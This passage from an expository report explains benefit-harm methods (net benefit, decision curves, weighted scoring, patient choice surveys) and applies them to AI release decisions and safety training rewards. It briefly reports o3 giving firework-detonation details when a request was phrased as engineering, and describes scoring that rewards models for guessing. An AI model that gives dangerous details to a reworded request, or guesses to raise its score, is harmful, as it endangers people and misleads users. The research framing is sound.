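The alternative to a ratio is net benefit, *B* − *kH*. Economists had been dividing a treatment's extra cost by its extra health benefit, which caused the same trouble with signs and infinite intervals. In 1998 the health economists Aaron Stinnett and John Mullahy argued for a measure of this kind instead. Medical researchers also use net benefit to account for side effects. *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment* describes a version that subtracts a treatment's total expected harms from its total expected benefits, using patients' preferences to value the harms.

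For the invented company, *k* is the number of points of task success it would give up to avoid one harmful answer per million conversations. Before choosing *k*, the company can find out which values would change its decision.

| Exchange rate *k* | Hold | Restricted release | Full release | Nearly useless model | Highest net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 59.2 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 5.0 | Full release |
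| 0.5 | 40 | 47 | 15 | 4.5 | Restricted release |
| 1.3 | 8 | 7 | −81 | 3.7 | Hold |
| 2 | −20 | −28 | −165 | 3 | Nearly useless model |

Restricted release gains 12 points over hold and adds 10 harmful answers, so it is better than hold if *k* is below 12/10, or 1.2. Full release gains another 3 points and adds 70 more harmful answers, so it is better than restricted release only if *k* is below 3/70, or about 0.043. Restricted release is best when *k* is between 0.043 and 1.2, an almost thirtyfold range.

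With 100 million conversations a year and one task in each, these limits mean that restricted release is best for anyone who would give up between about 430 and 12,000 completed tasks to avoid one harmful answer. If the score also subtracts one point of task success for each point of over-refusal, the range for *k* narrows to between 0.1 and 0.9.

The nearly useless model wins only if *k* is above about 1.4. Harmful answers then count so heavily that the company should also ask whether to keep its current model in service, because Hold's net benefit falls to zero when *k* reaches 1.5, its original ratio. A ratio of totals like this is useful for deciding whether an option is better than having no model at all, but not for choosing between two models.

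A ratio of differences is useful once there is an exchange rate to compare it with. Restricted release gains 1.2 points per extra harmful answer over hold, so the company should prefer it to hold if it counts each harmful answer as a loss of less than 1.2 points. The company also has to check separately whether moving from restricted to full release is worthwhile, because comparing each option only with hold can miss the best one. Suppose the exchange rate, *k*, is 0.1 points per harmful answer. Full release gains 15 points over hold for 80 more harmful answers, or about 0.19 points each, so it is better than hold. But restricted release is better still, with a net benefit of 67 compared with 63.

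Subtracting totals also accounts for how many people use the model. At *k* = 0.1, one harmful answer cancels out 1,000 completed tasks. Restricted release then has a yearly net benefit over hold of 11 million tasks if all conversations move to the new model, but only 1.1 million if a tenth of them do. Full release has a net benefit of 7 million, so it is the better choice if few customers would take up the restricted version. The ratio doesn't show this difference because it is 12,000 tasks per harmful answer however many customers use the restricted version.

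Subtraction also makes the uncertainty easier to handle. With the standard errors from the Fieller example and *k* at 0.3, restricted release has a net benefit over hold of 9 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.7 to 14.3. If *k* is 1, the net benefit is 2 points, with an interval of about −10 to 14. The second interval is wide, but it is finite and includes zero. Fieller's interval is closely related. It contains the exchange rates at which we can't tell from the data whether restricted release is better or worse than hold. It has no upper end because the company isn't sure that restricted release causes more harmful answers, and no exchange rate, however high, can remove that doubt.

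Net benefit also has a weakness, since it gives every unit of harm the same weight. The ten-thousandth harmful answer counts as much as the first, even if customers have lost trust in the company by then. The calculation above also leaves out the last row of the company's table, the chance of a catastrophe, for which an exchange rate is much harder to defend.

### Decision curves

Doctors who use a test to decide whom to treat face a similar trade-off. Treating a patient who has the disease is a benefit, and treating one who doesn't is a harm. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula for their net benefit back to Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built decision curve analysis on it in 2006:

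$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, *TP* (true positives) is the number of sick patients treated, and *FP* (false positives) is the number of healthy patients treated. The threshold *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability of disease at which a doctor would be undecided about treatment. At that probability, the expected benefit of treatment equals the expected harm, so *p*<sub>t</sub> times the benefit of treating a sick patient equals (1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>) times the harm of treating a healthy one. The exchange rate is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating a sick one, which is therefore *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>).

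*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, and each unnecessary procedure cancels a quarter of the benefit of finding a cancer. Many doctors could say how likely a cancer would have to be before they recommended surgery, though few could name an exchange rate.

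A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers with different values can each find the threshold that fits theirs. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5%, where a missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, to 30%, where it counts as about 2.3 times as bad. Researchers also plot the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one, because a test is worth using only at thresholds where its net benefit is higher than both.

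An AI developer could evaluate a safety filter in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 950 of those along with 9,990 harmless ones (all invented figures). If letting a harmful request through is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the 9,990 mistakes cancel about 526 of the 950 correct blocks, and the filter is worth having. If it is only 2.3 times as bad, the mistakes outweigh the correct blocks more than four to one, and the developer would do better without the filter. The filter breaks even when letting a harmful request through is about 10.5 times as bad. A developer might well use such a filter for questions about pathogens but not for questions about swearing.

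### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some tests of AI models already subtract harm from benefit. In a test of factual knowledge, a correct answer is the benefit and a wrong one, which may mislead the user, is the harm. Most tests, however, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring encourages developers to train models that guess. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so under the usual scoring it still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

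Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when it is more than *t* confident and otherwise say that it doesn't know. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. The penalty is the same exchange rate as in a decision curve, with the target in place of the doctor's threshold.

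Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a fixed penalty of 1 point on 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* questions left unanswered, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

The penalty for wrong answers changes which model comes first. Of the 36 models in the original 2025 test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most correct answers, at 39% each. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% but came first with a score of 4.8, because only about 31% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. GPT-5 would have beaten it only if the penalty had been below roughly one sixth of a point per wrong answer.

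A model that answered nothing would have scored zero and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. But this result can be reasonable. If a wrong answer does as much damage as a correct one does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model. With a penalty of 3, even Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored about −58. Its users might have found it valuable for suggesting ideas they could check, but dangerous for drug doses.

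Jackson and colleagues also report the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that weren't fully correct, including refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the guesses do. A model that knew 99 answers out of 100 and guessed the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that knew none of the answers, guessed wrong on 10 questions and refused the other 90 would have a rate of 10%, despite giving ten times as many wrong answers.

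A fixed penalty in training also teaches the model to take the same approach to risk with every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a model to follow confidence targets in the prompt, but the model didn't change its behavior when the target changed. The paper's own method trains models to answer or abstain depending on the target. With such a model, someone looking for ideas could set a low target and a pharmacist a high one, and the developer wouldn't have to choose a single penalty for both.

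## Adding benefits and harms with weights

Net benefit uses one exchange rate between one benefit and one harm, and each further criterion needs another rate. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a procedure for getting these rates from the decision-makers and combining all the criteria into a weighted score. For the invented company, MCDA ranks restricted release first, but a moderate change in the weights moves full release to the top. Stretching one of the scales without adjusting its weight, an easy mistake, has the same effect.

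### Building the score

The company sets aside the chance of a catastrophe and works with the other three rows of its table. For each criterion it picks a worst and a best value, far enough apart to cover every option. An option at the worst value gets 0, an option at the best value gets 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion:

$$v = \frac{x - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

Restricted release completes 72% of tasks. On a scale from 60% to 80% that is 12 points out of 20, so it gets 0.6.

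| Criterion | Range, worst to best | Hold | Restricted release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 60% to 80% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Over-refusal | 10% to 0% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Harmful answers per million conversations | 200 to 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

On a straight-line scale, cutting harmful answers from 200 to 150 is worth as much as cutting them from 50 to 0. A company that values these two reductions differently can use a curve instead.

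The managers then set the swing weights. They imagine a model at the worst end of all three ranges, which completes 60% of tasks, refuses 10% of legitimate requests and gives 200 harmful answers per million conversations. They pick the one criterion they would most want to move to its best value. Suppose they pick harmful answers, so that swing gets 100 points. They think raising task success from 60% to 80% would be worth 80% as much, and ending over-refusal 20% as much, so those swings get 80 and 20 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for harmful answers, 0.4 for task success and 0.1 for over-refusal.

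The score of an option *a* is then

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(a),$$

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of criterion *i* and *v*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is the option's value on it. Restricted release scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.655. Full release scores 0.58 and hold 0.47.

These weights imply an exchange rate between task success and harmful answers, which the managers should work out before trusting the result. Twenty points of task success are worth 0.4, or 0.02 each, and 200 harmful answers per million are worth 0.5, or 0.0025 each. One harmful answer per million therefore counts as much as 0.125 points of task success, which is the *k* of the net benefit formula. At 100 million conversations a year, the managers would give up 125,000 completed tasks to avoid 100 harmful answers, or 1,250 tasks for each one. If that number surprises them, they can change the points behind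 the weights.

### A weight means nothing without its range

Another group of managers might give task success 100 points, over-refusal 20 and harmful answers 60. Full release then comes out just ahead, as the second row below shows. The third row uses the first group's weights but widens the range for harmful answers to 1,000.

| Swing points (tasks, over-refusal, harmful answers) | Range for harmful answers | Hold | Restricted release | Full release |
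|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 20, 100 | 200 to 0 | 0.47 | **0.655** | 0.58 |
| 100, 20, 60 | 200 to 0 | 0.344 | 0.628 | **0.639** |
| 80, 20, 100 | 1,000 to 0 | 0.55 | 0.755 | **0.82** |
| 80, 20, 500 | 1,000 to 0 | 0.823 | **0.885** | 0.86 |

The second group has different values, since its points imply giving up 600 tasks, instead of 1,250, to avoid one harmful answer. In the third row nobody's values have changed, but the same weight of 0.5 now covers 1,000 harmful answers instead of 200. Each one therefore counts a fifth as much, and the number of tasks worth giving up to avoid it falls to 250. The last row corrects this by raising the points in proportion. If avoiding 200 harmful answers is worth 100 points, avoiding 1,000 is worth 500, and restricted release ranks first again.

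Phillips and Zafiropoulos (2013), in *Supplement 2 to Wave 1 Case Study Report 1:b:iii*, explain weights by comparing temperature scales. Going from 0 to 100 degrees is a bigger change in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. To set a weight, they ask how big the difference is between the two ends of a scale and how much you care about it. The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls this step, swing weighting, "the critical element" of the method.

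The first group's choice is fairly robust to changes in a single weight, though changing several at once is a harder test. With the other swings at 80 and 20 points, restricted release scores highest as long as the swing for harmful answers is between about 57 and 840 points.

### When adding is the wrong rule

A weighted sum is valid only if the value of improving on one criterion doesn't depend on the level of another. The managers gave over-refusal 20 points when the imaginary model completed 60% of its tasks. They can test this condition by asking whether they would give the same swing 20 points if the model completed 80%.

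Strictly, the company shouldn't add refusals and task success as separate criteria. It counts task success only among the tasks that the model attempts, so each refusal it removes leads to 0.6 completed tasks at the bottom of the task success range and 0.8 at the top. It could instead multiply the share of legitimate requests that the model attempts by its success rate, which gives the share of all legitimate requests that it completes. This is 58.2% for hold, 67.7% for restricted release and 73.5% for full release. With this as a single criterion, on a range from 54% to 80% and with the combined weight of 0.5, the three options score 0.48, 0.64 and 0.58 overall. These scores are almost the same as before, so adding was good enough here.

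Harmful answers and general ability may be less suited to a weighted sum. An answer about breaking into a computer is more dangerous from a model that writes working code than from one that makes mistakes, so each harmful answer may do more harm as task success rises. If so, the weighted sum gives the most capable option too high a score. Counting serious and minor harmful answers separately would help, because the company could then include the extra danger in its estimates, which a fixed weight leaves out.

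### Scoring a drug after the fact

The most complete worked examples come from PROTECT, a European partnership between public bodies and drug companies that the EMA coordinated. One of its test cases was efalizumab, a drug for moderate to severe psoriasis in adults whose other treatments had failed. The EU approved it in September 2004. In February 2009 the EMA's committee recommended suspending it after reports of PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection, and the European Commission withdrew it from the market that June.

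On 1 December 2011 members of the project met for a day and tried to score the drug as a regulator would have in early 2009. They chose five benefits and ten harms, leaving out effects that couldn't have changed the balance.

| Criterion | Range, worst to best | Efalizumab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose psoriasis score fell by 75% | 0% to 60% | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| Patients whose doctor rated them clear or almost clear | 0% to 40% | 29.5% | 5.1% |
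| Improvement on a quality-of-life questionnaire | 0 to 10 points | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Infections needing hospital treatment, per 100 patient-years | 3 to 0 | 2.83 | 1.4 |
| Cases of PML | 5 to 0 | 3 | 0 |

The group weighted the benefits first, giving 100 points to the 75% improvement and 80 each to the doctors' ratings and quality of life. Among the harms, they gave PML 100 and serious infections 20. They also drew a curve for PML, so that the first few cases counted most. They then compared the top benefit with the top harm. After what Phillips and Zafiropoulos call considerable debate, they gave the benefit twice the weight of the harm, though not everyone accepted this. Avoiding five cases of PML was therefore worth half as much as getting 60% of patients to a 75% improvement.

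Efalizumab scored 51 out of 100 and the placebo 31. If the group had given the two swings equal weight, the scores would have been 43 and 42. PML was the only criterion for which changing the weight came close to reversing the ranking. The group could have changed any other weight considerably without putting the placebo first.

So the model favoured a drug that the regulators had removed. Phillips and Zafiropoulos see no necessary conflict, because "Models don't make decisions; people do", and different inputs would have given a different answer. Some inputs were open to question. The trials measured the main benefit after 12 weeks, while the main harm appeared after more than three years of treatment, and PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* found no method with clear guidance for such a gap. Regulators and the company had also discussed limiting treatment to two years. Nobody had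 data on that option, so the model left it out, although it was the closest equivalent to a restricted release of an AI model.

A more basic problem is that the PML row counts cases, and the number of cases depends on how many people took the drug. Five cases against 60% of patients is a very different trade-off for 1,000 patients than for 100,000, yet the table doesn't give the number of patients. PROTECT had little choice, because the reports came from ordinary medical practice. PROTECT's *What are the key messages?* acknowledges that the project couldn't properly estimate how often several of the side effects occurred. The count itself is also uncertain. PROTECT's *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA-Deterministic)*, a web summary of the same exercise, lists four cases instead of three. One more case would lower the drug's score by at most about 5 points under the two-to-one weights,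 but it could decide the near-tie at equal weights.

For rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, PROTECT collected weights through an online survey instead of a meeting. It intended the answers as swing weights, but respondents were asked only to rate how important each effect was, from 0 to 10. Two or three doctors and regulators answered each question. For death, one answered 0 and the other 10, so it averaged 5, while insomnia averaged 7. According to PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)*, the team also chose the ranges "arbitrarily", in line with the data and a doctor's opinion. The placebo scored higher than rimonabant with 42.5% of the weight on benefits and 57.5% on risks, but it would have scored lower if benefits had received about 44%. Their weight would have been 43.9% if one of the three people who rated benefits overall had given them one more point.

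### The argument over writing weights down

The efalizumab group couldn't recover the regulators' reasoning from the public documents, which go back to 2004 and don't make clear which effects the assessors considered relevant, let alone how much weight each one had. The committee had described the benefits as "modest". Phillips and Zafiropoulos point out that this could mean either that few patients improve or that patients improve only a little. Fewer than a third of patients reached the 75% improvement, but those who did got a lot of relief, which someone reading "modest" might not realise.

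A decision still implies weights when nobody writes them down. If the committee had agreed with everything else in the model, its decision would mean it cared more about avoiding five cases of PML than about 60% of patients improving by 75%. Suppose the invented company accepts its own estimates, counts a point of over-refusal as half a point of task success, and chooses full release over restricted release. It has then valued avoiding a harmful answer at less than about 700 completed tasks, a figure that people whom such an answer could hurt might want to discuss.

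The PROTECT cases give some support to the FDA's complaint that such weights are arbitrary. One result depended on a ratio that part of the group disputed, and the other on a handful of survey answers. Inferring weights from past decisions can also mislead. The committee may have valued each case of PML just as the model did but expected many more cases to emerge. Anyone inferring weights from its decision would then mistake doubt about the evidence for a heavy weight on PML.

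That is a good reason not to claim to know the regulators' weights, but a weaker reason not to state weights in a new decision. The people who objected to the two-to-one weighting could at least see that one-to-one would produce a tie. Phillips and Zafiropoulos also find that a group can agree on what to do without agreeing on every input. However, two of the six participants they list worked for Merck Serono, which sold the drug, and whose weights a model uses is a separate question.

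Judging the criteria separately also seems to make people more consistent. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), paid raters compared pairs of AI answers. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. The experts who rated hazardous science answers for Li and colleagues also had difficulty judging overall harm consistently.

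### How AI training combines helpfulness and safety

AI developers already combine helpfulness and safety when they train models with reinforcement learning. A formula must give each of the model's answers a single number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The table compares three formulas, using invented scores from 0 to 1 for four answers to a question about a dangerous chemical.

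| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | *Llama 2*, tagged prompt | *Llama 2*, other prompt | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | **1.0** | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General safety advice | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.75** | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.54** |
| Detailed, partly unsafe | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.40 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

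Equal weights treat the bare refusal and the dangerous instructions as equally good, which few developers would accept. Meta's formula in *Llama 2* (2023) switches between two scores instead of adding them:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if Meta tagged the prompt as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *R*<sub>s</sub> is the safety score and *R*<sub>h</sub> the helpfulness score. For tagged prompts only safety counts, so the bare refusal wins. For other prompts safety counts only below the cut-off, so the partly unsafe answer wins. This assumes that Meta can recognise the risky cases, but on Meta's safety tests the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. A tiny change in the safety score can also change the reward hugely, since an answer with perfect helpfulness gets 1.0 if its safety score is 0.15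 but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

Dai and colleagues trained a model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. The reward was helpfulness minus λ times harm, much like net benefit, except that λ rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once the model was within it. The developer chooses the limit, and training finds the λ needed to meet it. The team also tried seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate values, 1 and 2, still did worse than the changing λ. Over three rounds, the harmful share of answers to the team's test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, although the starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had few safeguards.

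Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they required only that the average meet it. Their harm score is negative for safe answers, so many very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. Anyone setting a limit on what a release may do would have to specify whether it applies to the average user or to the worst case.

OpenAI multiplies. It trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. The reward for an answer is

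$$r = h \times s,$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each from 0 to 1. If either is zero, so is the reward. Between the extremes, enough helpfulness can still make up for lost safety, since doubling *h* cancels out halving *s*. Multiplying deliberately breaks the condition for adding, because extra safety is worth nothing when the answer is useless. A refusal can still earn a good reward, but it has to explain itself or suggest a safe alternative, which counts as helpfulness.

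The earlier model o3 was trained mainly to decide when to refuse, and its answers depended heavily on how people phrased a request. It gave full technical details for setting off a firework compound from a distance when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 answered the engineering version with general guidance and left out the technical details. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts, GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points where the user's purpose was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old one. They rated the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and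 less helpful in 30%.

Yuan and colleagues reported the share of safe answers and, for those answers only, a helpfulness grade from 1 to 4, instead of using the product. They also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were graded as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. Neither the product nor a count of safe and unsafe answers would show that difference clearly.

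### Why a training reward is not a release rule

A reward only has to rank possible answers to the same request. It doesn't need to reflect how many people will ask, who they are or what they could do with the answer, all of which matter when deciding whether to release a model. Designers also choose a reward partly because it trains well. For example, Meta rescaled the combined *Llama 2* score to keep training stable, a goal unrelated to how much harm is acceptable.

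Multiplying is a particular problem for release options because the result depends on where each scale starts. Using only the task success and harmful answer values from the first table, the products are 0 for hold, 0.45 for restricted release and 0.30 for full release. Hold gets zero, however safe it is, because its task success of 60% is the bottom of the range. If the range for task success started at 0% instead, the products would be 0.60, 0.675 and 0.375, and hold would move from last place to second. A weighted sum avoids this problem if the managers adjust the weight to the new range.

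A model will also usually score well on the reward used to train it. *Llama 2* checked its reward scores against a second, more general reward model and against human ratings, because the scores might drift away from human preferences. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs similar evidence from outside the training reward.

### Harm indices with the weights built in

Researchers have also published indices that rank models by harm, with weights they chose themselves. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs*, propose the Relative Danger Coefficient, which runs from 0 to 100. They sort a model's answers into good, uncertain (*U*), partially unsafe (*P*) and directly unsafe (*D*). With *N* answers in total and the weights they give, the coefficient is

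$$100 \times \frac{1.2\,U + 2.7\,P + 5\,D}{5N} + \text{penalties}.$$

They are wrong to argue that the exact weights matter little because any weights in the same order allow a valid comparison between models. Suppose one model gives 10 directly unsafe answers out of 100 and another gives 30 uncertain ones, and all their other answers are good. Leaving out penalties, the first scores 10 and the second 7.2. With weights of 2, 3 and 5, which keep the same order, the first still scores 10 but the second scores 12, so the ranking reverses. The weights therefore determine whether vague hints from one model count as worse than a few complete recipes from another, and a developer who adopts the index also adopts that judgment.

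The penalties also act as large weights. In a test of 170 prompts, one directly unsafe answer adds about 0.6 points. If that answer explains how to build a bomb, the severity penalty adds another 5. A model that is very inconsistent about what it refuses gets 15 points, the same as if 15% of its answers had been directly unsafe.

The index from Li and colleagues multiplies by each hazard's severity level instead. Three AI models vote on the level, and human experts settle the difficult cases. Multiplying by the level treats a level 5 hazard as exactly five times as bad as a level 1 hazard, although the levels only rank hazards by seriousness. On this index, AI agents that carry out long research tasks scored 32.3% higher on average than ordinary models. Weighting the worst hazards thousands of times as heavily as the mildest could give a very different percentage from the same answers.

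Neither index includes benefits. A developer could use one as the harm row in its own table, with a range and a swing weight, but the managers would struggle to judge how much the swing matters. A fall of 10 points on the Relative Danger Coefficient could mean that a tenth of the model's answers are no longer directly unsafe, or that the model no longer gives a few answers about bombs.

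## Whose trade-offs the weights express

The weights in the invented company's score came from its managers, and those for efalizumab came from one day's discussion among project members. Drug researchers often ask patients instead, because a patient who takes a drug usually gets its benefit and bears its risk. AI developers have no equally obvious group to ask. Users get much of a model's benefit, but the victim of a fraud or a cyberattack may never have used the model. Users and victims could reasonably want different release options.

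### Asking people to choose

Few people can say how much extra tiredness they would accept for a better chance of survival, but most can choose between two treatments. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers ask for a series of such choices and work out the trade-offs from the answers. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. The researchers chose five treatment features after reading earlier research and talking to patients and doctors. Each question described two treatments, and the patient had to pick one. The pair below is an invented example that uses feature levels from the study.

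| Feature | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| How the patient takes it | Tablets | 12-hour infusion |
| Chance of surviving five years | 20% | 40% |
| Risk of lasting skin problems | 20% | 10% |
| Risk of extreme tiredness | 10% | 60% |
| Hair loss | Thinning | None |

The team used software to find combinations that would reveal as much as possible about the trade-offs, wrote 36 pairs from them, and gave each patient 12 of the pairs.

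To analyse the answers, researchers assume that each treatment has a value *V* to the patient, which is a weighted sum of its features:

$$V = \beta_S S + \beta_T T + \dots$$

Here *S* is the chance of survival and *T* the risk of extreme tiredness, both in percentage points, and each β is a coefficient that the researchers have to estimate. People don't always pick the treatment with the higher *V*, because they make mistakes and care about things the researchers left out. The logit model therefore turns the difference in value into a probability:

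$$P(\text{choose B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_B - V_A)}}$$

A computer then finds the coefficients that make the patients' actual choices most likely. Veldwijk and colleagues used a version called a random parameter logit, in which the coefficients can differ between patients.

Suppose the coefficients are 0.08 for survival and −0.04 for tiredness (both invented). Ignoring the other three features, treatment B gains 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 from better survival and loses 50 × 0.04 = 2.0 from tiredness. Its value is 0.4 lower than A's, so about 40% of patients would choose it.

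The maximum acceptable risk is the increase in a harm that exactly cancels a given benefit:

$$\text{maximum acceptable risk} = \frac{\beta_S \times \Delta S}{|\beta_T|}$$

For 20 extra points of survival, patients would accept at most 1.6/0.04, or 40, extra points of tiredness. Treatment B adds 50, so most patients turn it down. The same two coefficients show that half a point of survival makes up for each point of tiredness. Researchers can also calculate the smallest benefit that would make up for a given side effect. In *Patient preferences for features of HER2-targeted treatment of advanced or metastatic breast cancer*, Mansfield, Botha and colleagues (2022) gave each of 302 patients nine choices and expressed this minimum in extra months before the cancer progressed.

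### Same patients, different weights

In swing weighting, people state their weights directly. The method works with small groups and needs no statistical model, whereas a choice experiment needs a large sample and specialists to design and analyse it. But once the survey for a choice experiment exists, each extra respondent costs little, so it is easier to reach a representative sample. Swing weighting usually takes place in a workshop, where someone can help participants who are ill or confused.

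Reliability is harder to compare. People answering a long series of choices may take shortcuts, such as looking only at survival, so a choice experiment can include only a few criteria. Researchers can catch some careless answers by including a pair in which one option is better in every way. In swing weighting, each person states each weight once, so the answers can't contradict each other, but they may be poorly thought out.

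Veldwijk and colleagues had every patient do both exercises. These are the average weights for the 158 Italians.

| Change from worst to best | Choice experiment | Swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival, 10% to 40% | 63% | 33% |
| Risk of extreme tiredness, 60% to 10% | 16% | 19% |
| Complete hair loss to none | 8% | 14% |
| Risk of lasting skin problems, 40% to 10% | 8% | 16% |
| 24-hour infusion to tablets | 5% | 18% |

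Survival had the highest weight under both methods, but its weight was almost twice as high in the choice experiment. The Belgian results were similar, at 59% and 31%. The gap is large enough to change a decision. On the Italian averages, one extra point of survival is worth about 6.6 points of tiredness in the choice experiment and 2.9 in swing weighting. If a drug adds 5 points of survival and 20 points of tiredness, patients would accept up to 33 points of tiredness for that benefit by the first figure but only about 14 by the second, so the drug is worth taking only by the first.

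Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that swing weighting understated the importance of survival. Patients could give each of the other features up to 100 points, so they could rate everything as fairly important. When 14 of the Italian patients later had to divide a fixed 100 points among the features, their weights were closer to those from the choice experiment. The patients also did the swing weighting online, although the method was designed to be done with a trained helper. They found it no easier than the choice experiment, which Veldwijk and colleagues recommend until there is more evidence. A developer that surveys people about AI should expect the survey method to affect the results, and could test how much by trying two methods on the same people.

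### The obesity device survey

The FDA first considered survey evidence of this kind in an approval in January 2015, according to *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* by RTI, a research institute that had developed the survey with FDA staff. In the survey, 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30 chose between imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features. The researchers used the results to build a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss patients would accept from a device with known risks, or the highest risk of death they would accept for a known weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years.

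The FDA approved Maestro, an implant that acts on nerves, even though it had missed its targets in the main trial. Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reported that the agency relied in part on the survey, which showed that obese patients would take more risk in exchange for weight loss. The survey helped the FDA judge whether a disappointing effect might still be worth the risk to some patients.

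The 10% figure applies only to risk-tolerant patients, and more cautious ones would want to lose more weight for the same risk. A score based on average weights could therefore reject a device that a sizeable minority wanted. Approval lets those patients have it while the others decline. The survey's researchers similarly argued that measuring how much preferences differ allows the FDA to approve effective devices for risk-tolerant patients. This argument depends on cautious people being able to decline the risk, but a pensioner who doesn't subscribe to an AI model can still be targeted by fraud written with it.

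### Patients, doctors and regulators

Doctors' preferences are a poor substitute for patients'. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, a review of earlier research, found that patients valued the health benefit more than doctors did and would accept a higher risk of side effects. The size of the gap varied across studies.

A gap like this matters most when the options have similar scores. Efalizumab scored far above the placebo when its main benefit counted twice as much as its main harm, but their scores were almost equal when the benefit and harm had equal weights. Patients and doctors who all gave the benefit about twice the weight would have chosen the drug, even if their exact weights differed slightly. A group that gave the harm somewhat more weight than the benefit would have chosen the placebo.

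In an EMA pilot, 98 regulators, 29 patients or carers, and 12 health professionals filled in the same short online questionnaire about which outcomes of treatment for advanced cancer they would prefer (Postmus, Mavris and colleagues, 2016, *Incorporating patient preferences into drug development and regulatory decision making*). The researchers then met the participants to check that the answers reflected their views. Postmus and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire was easy to use and precise enough to show how preferences varied among the participants.

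A pilot of this size is much weaker evidence about cancer patients in general. If half of the 29 patients and carers preferred one outcome, the share among all such people could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, even if the 29 were a random sample. A regulator would need a larger study before using such answers to overrule its staff's weights.

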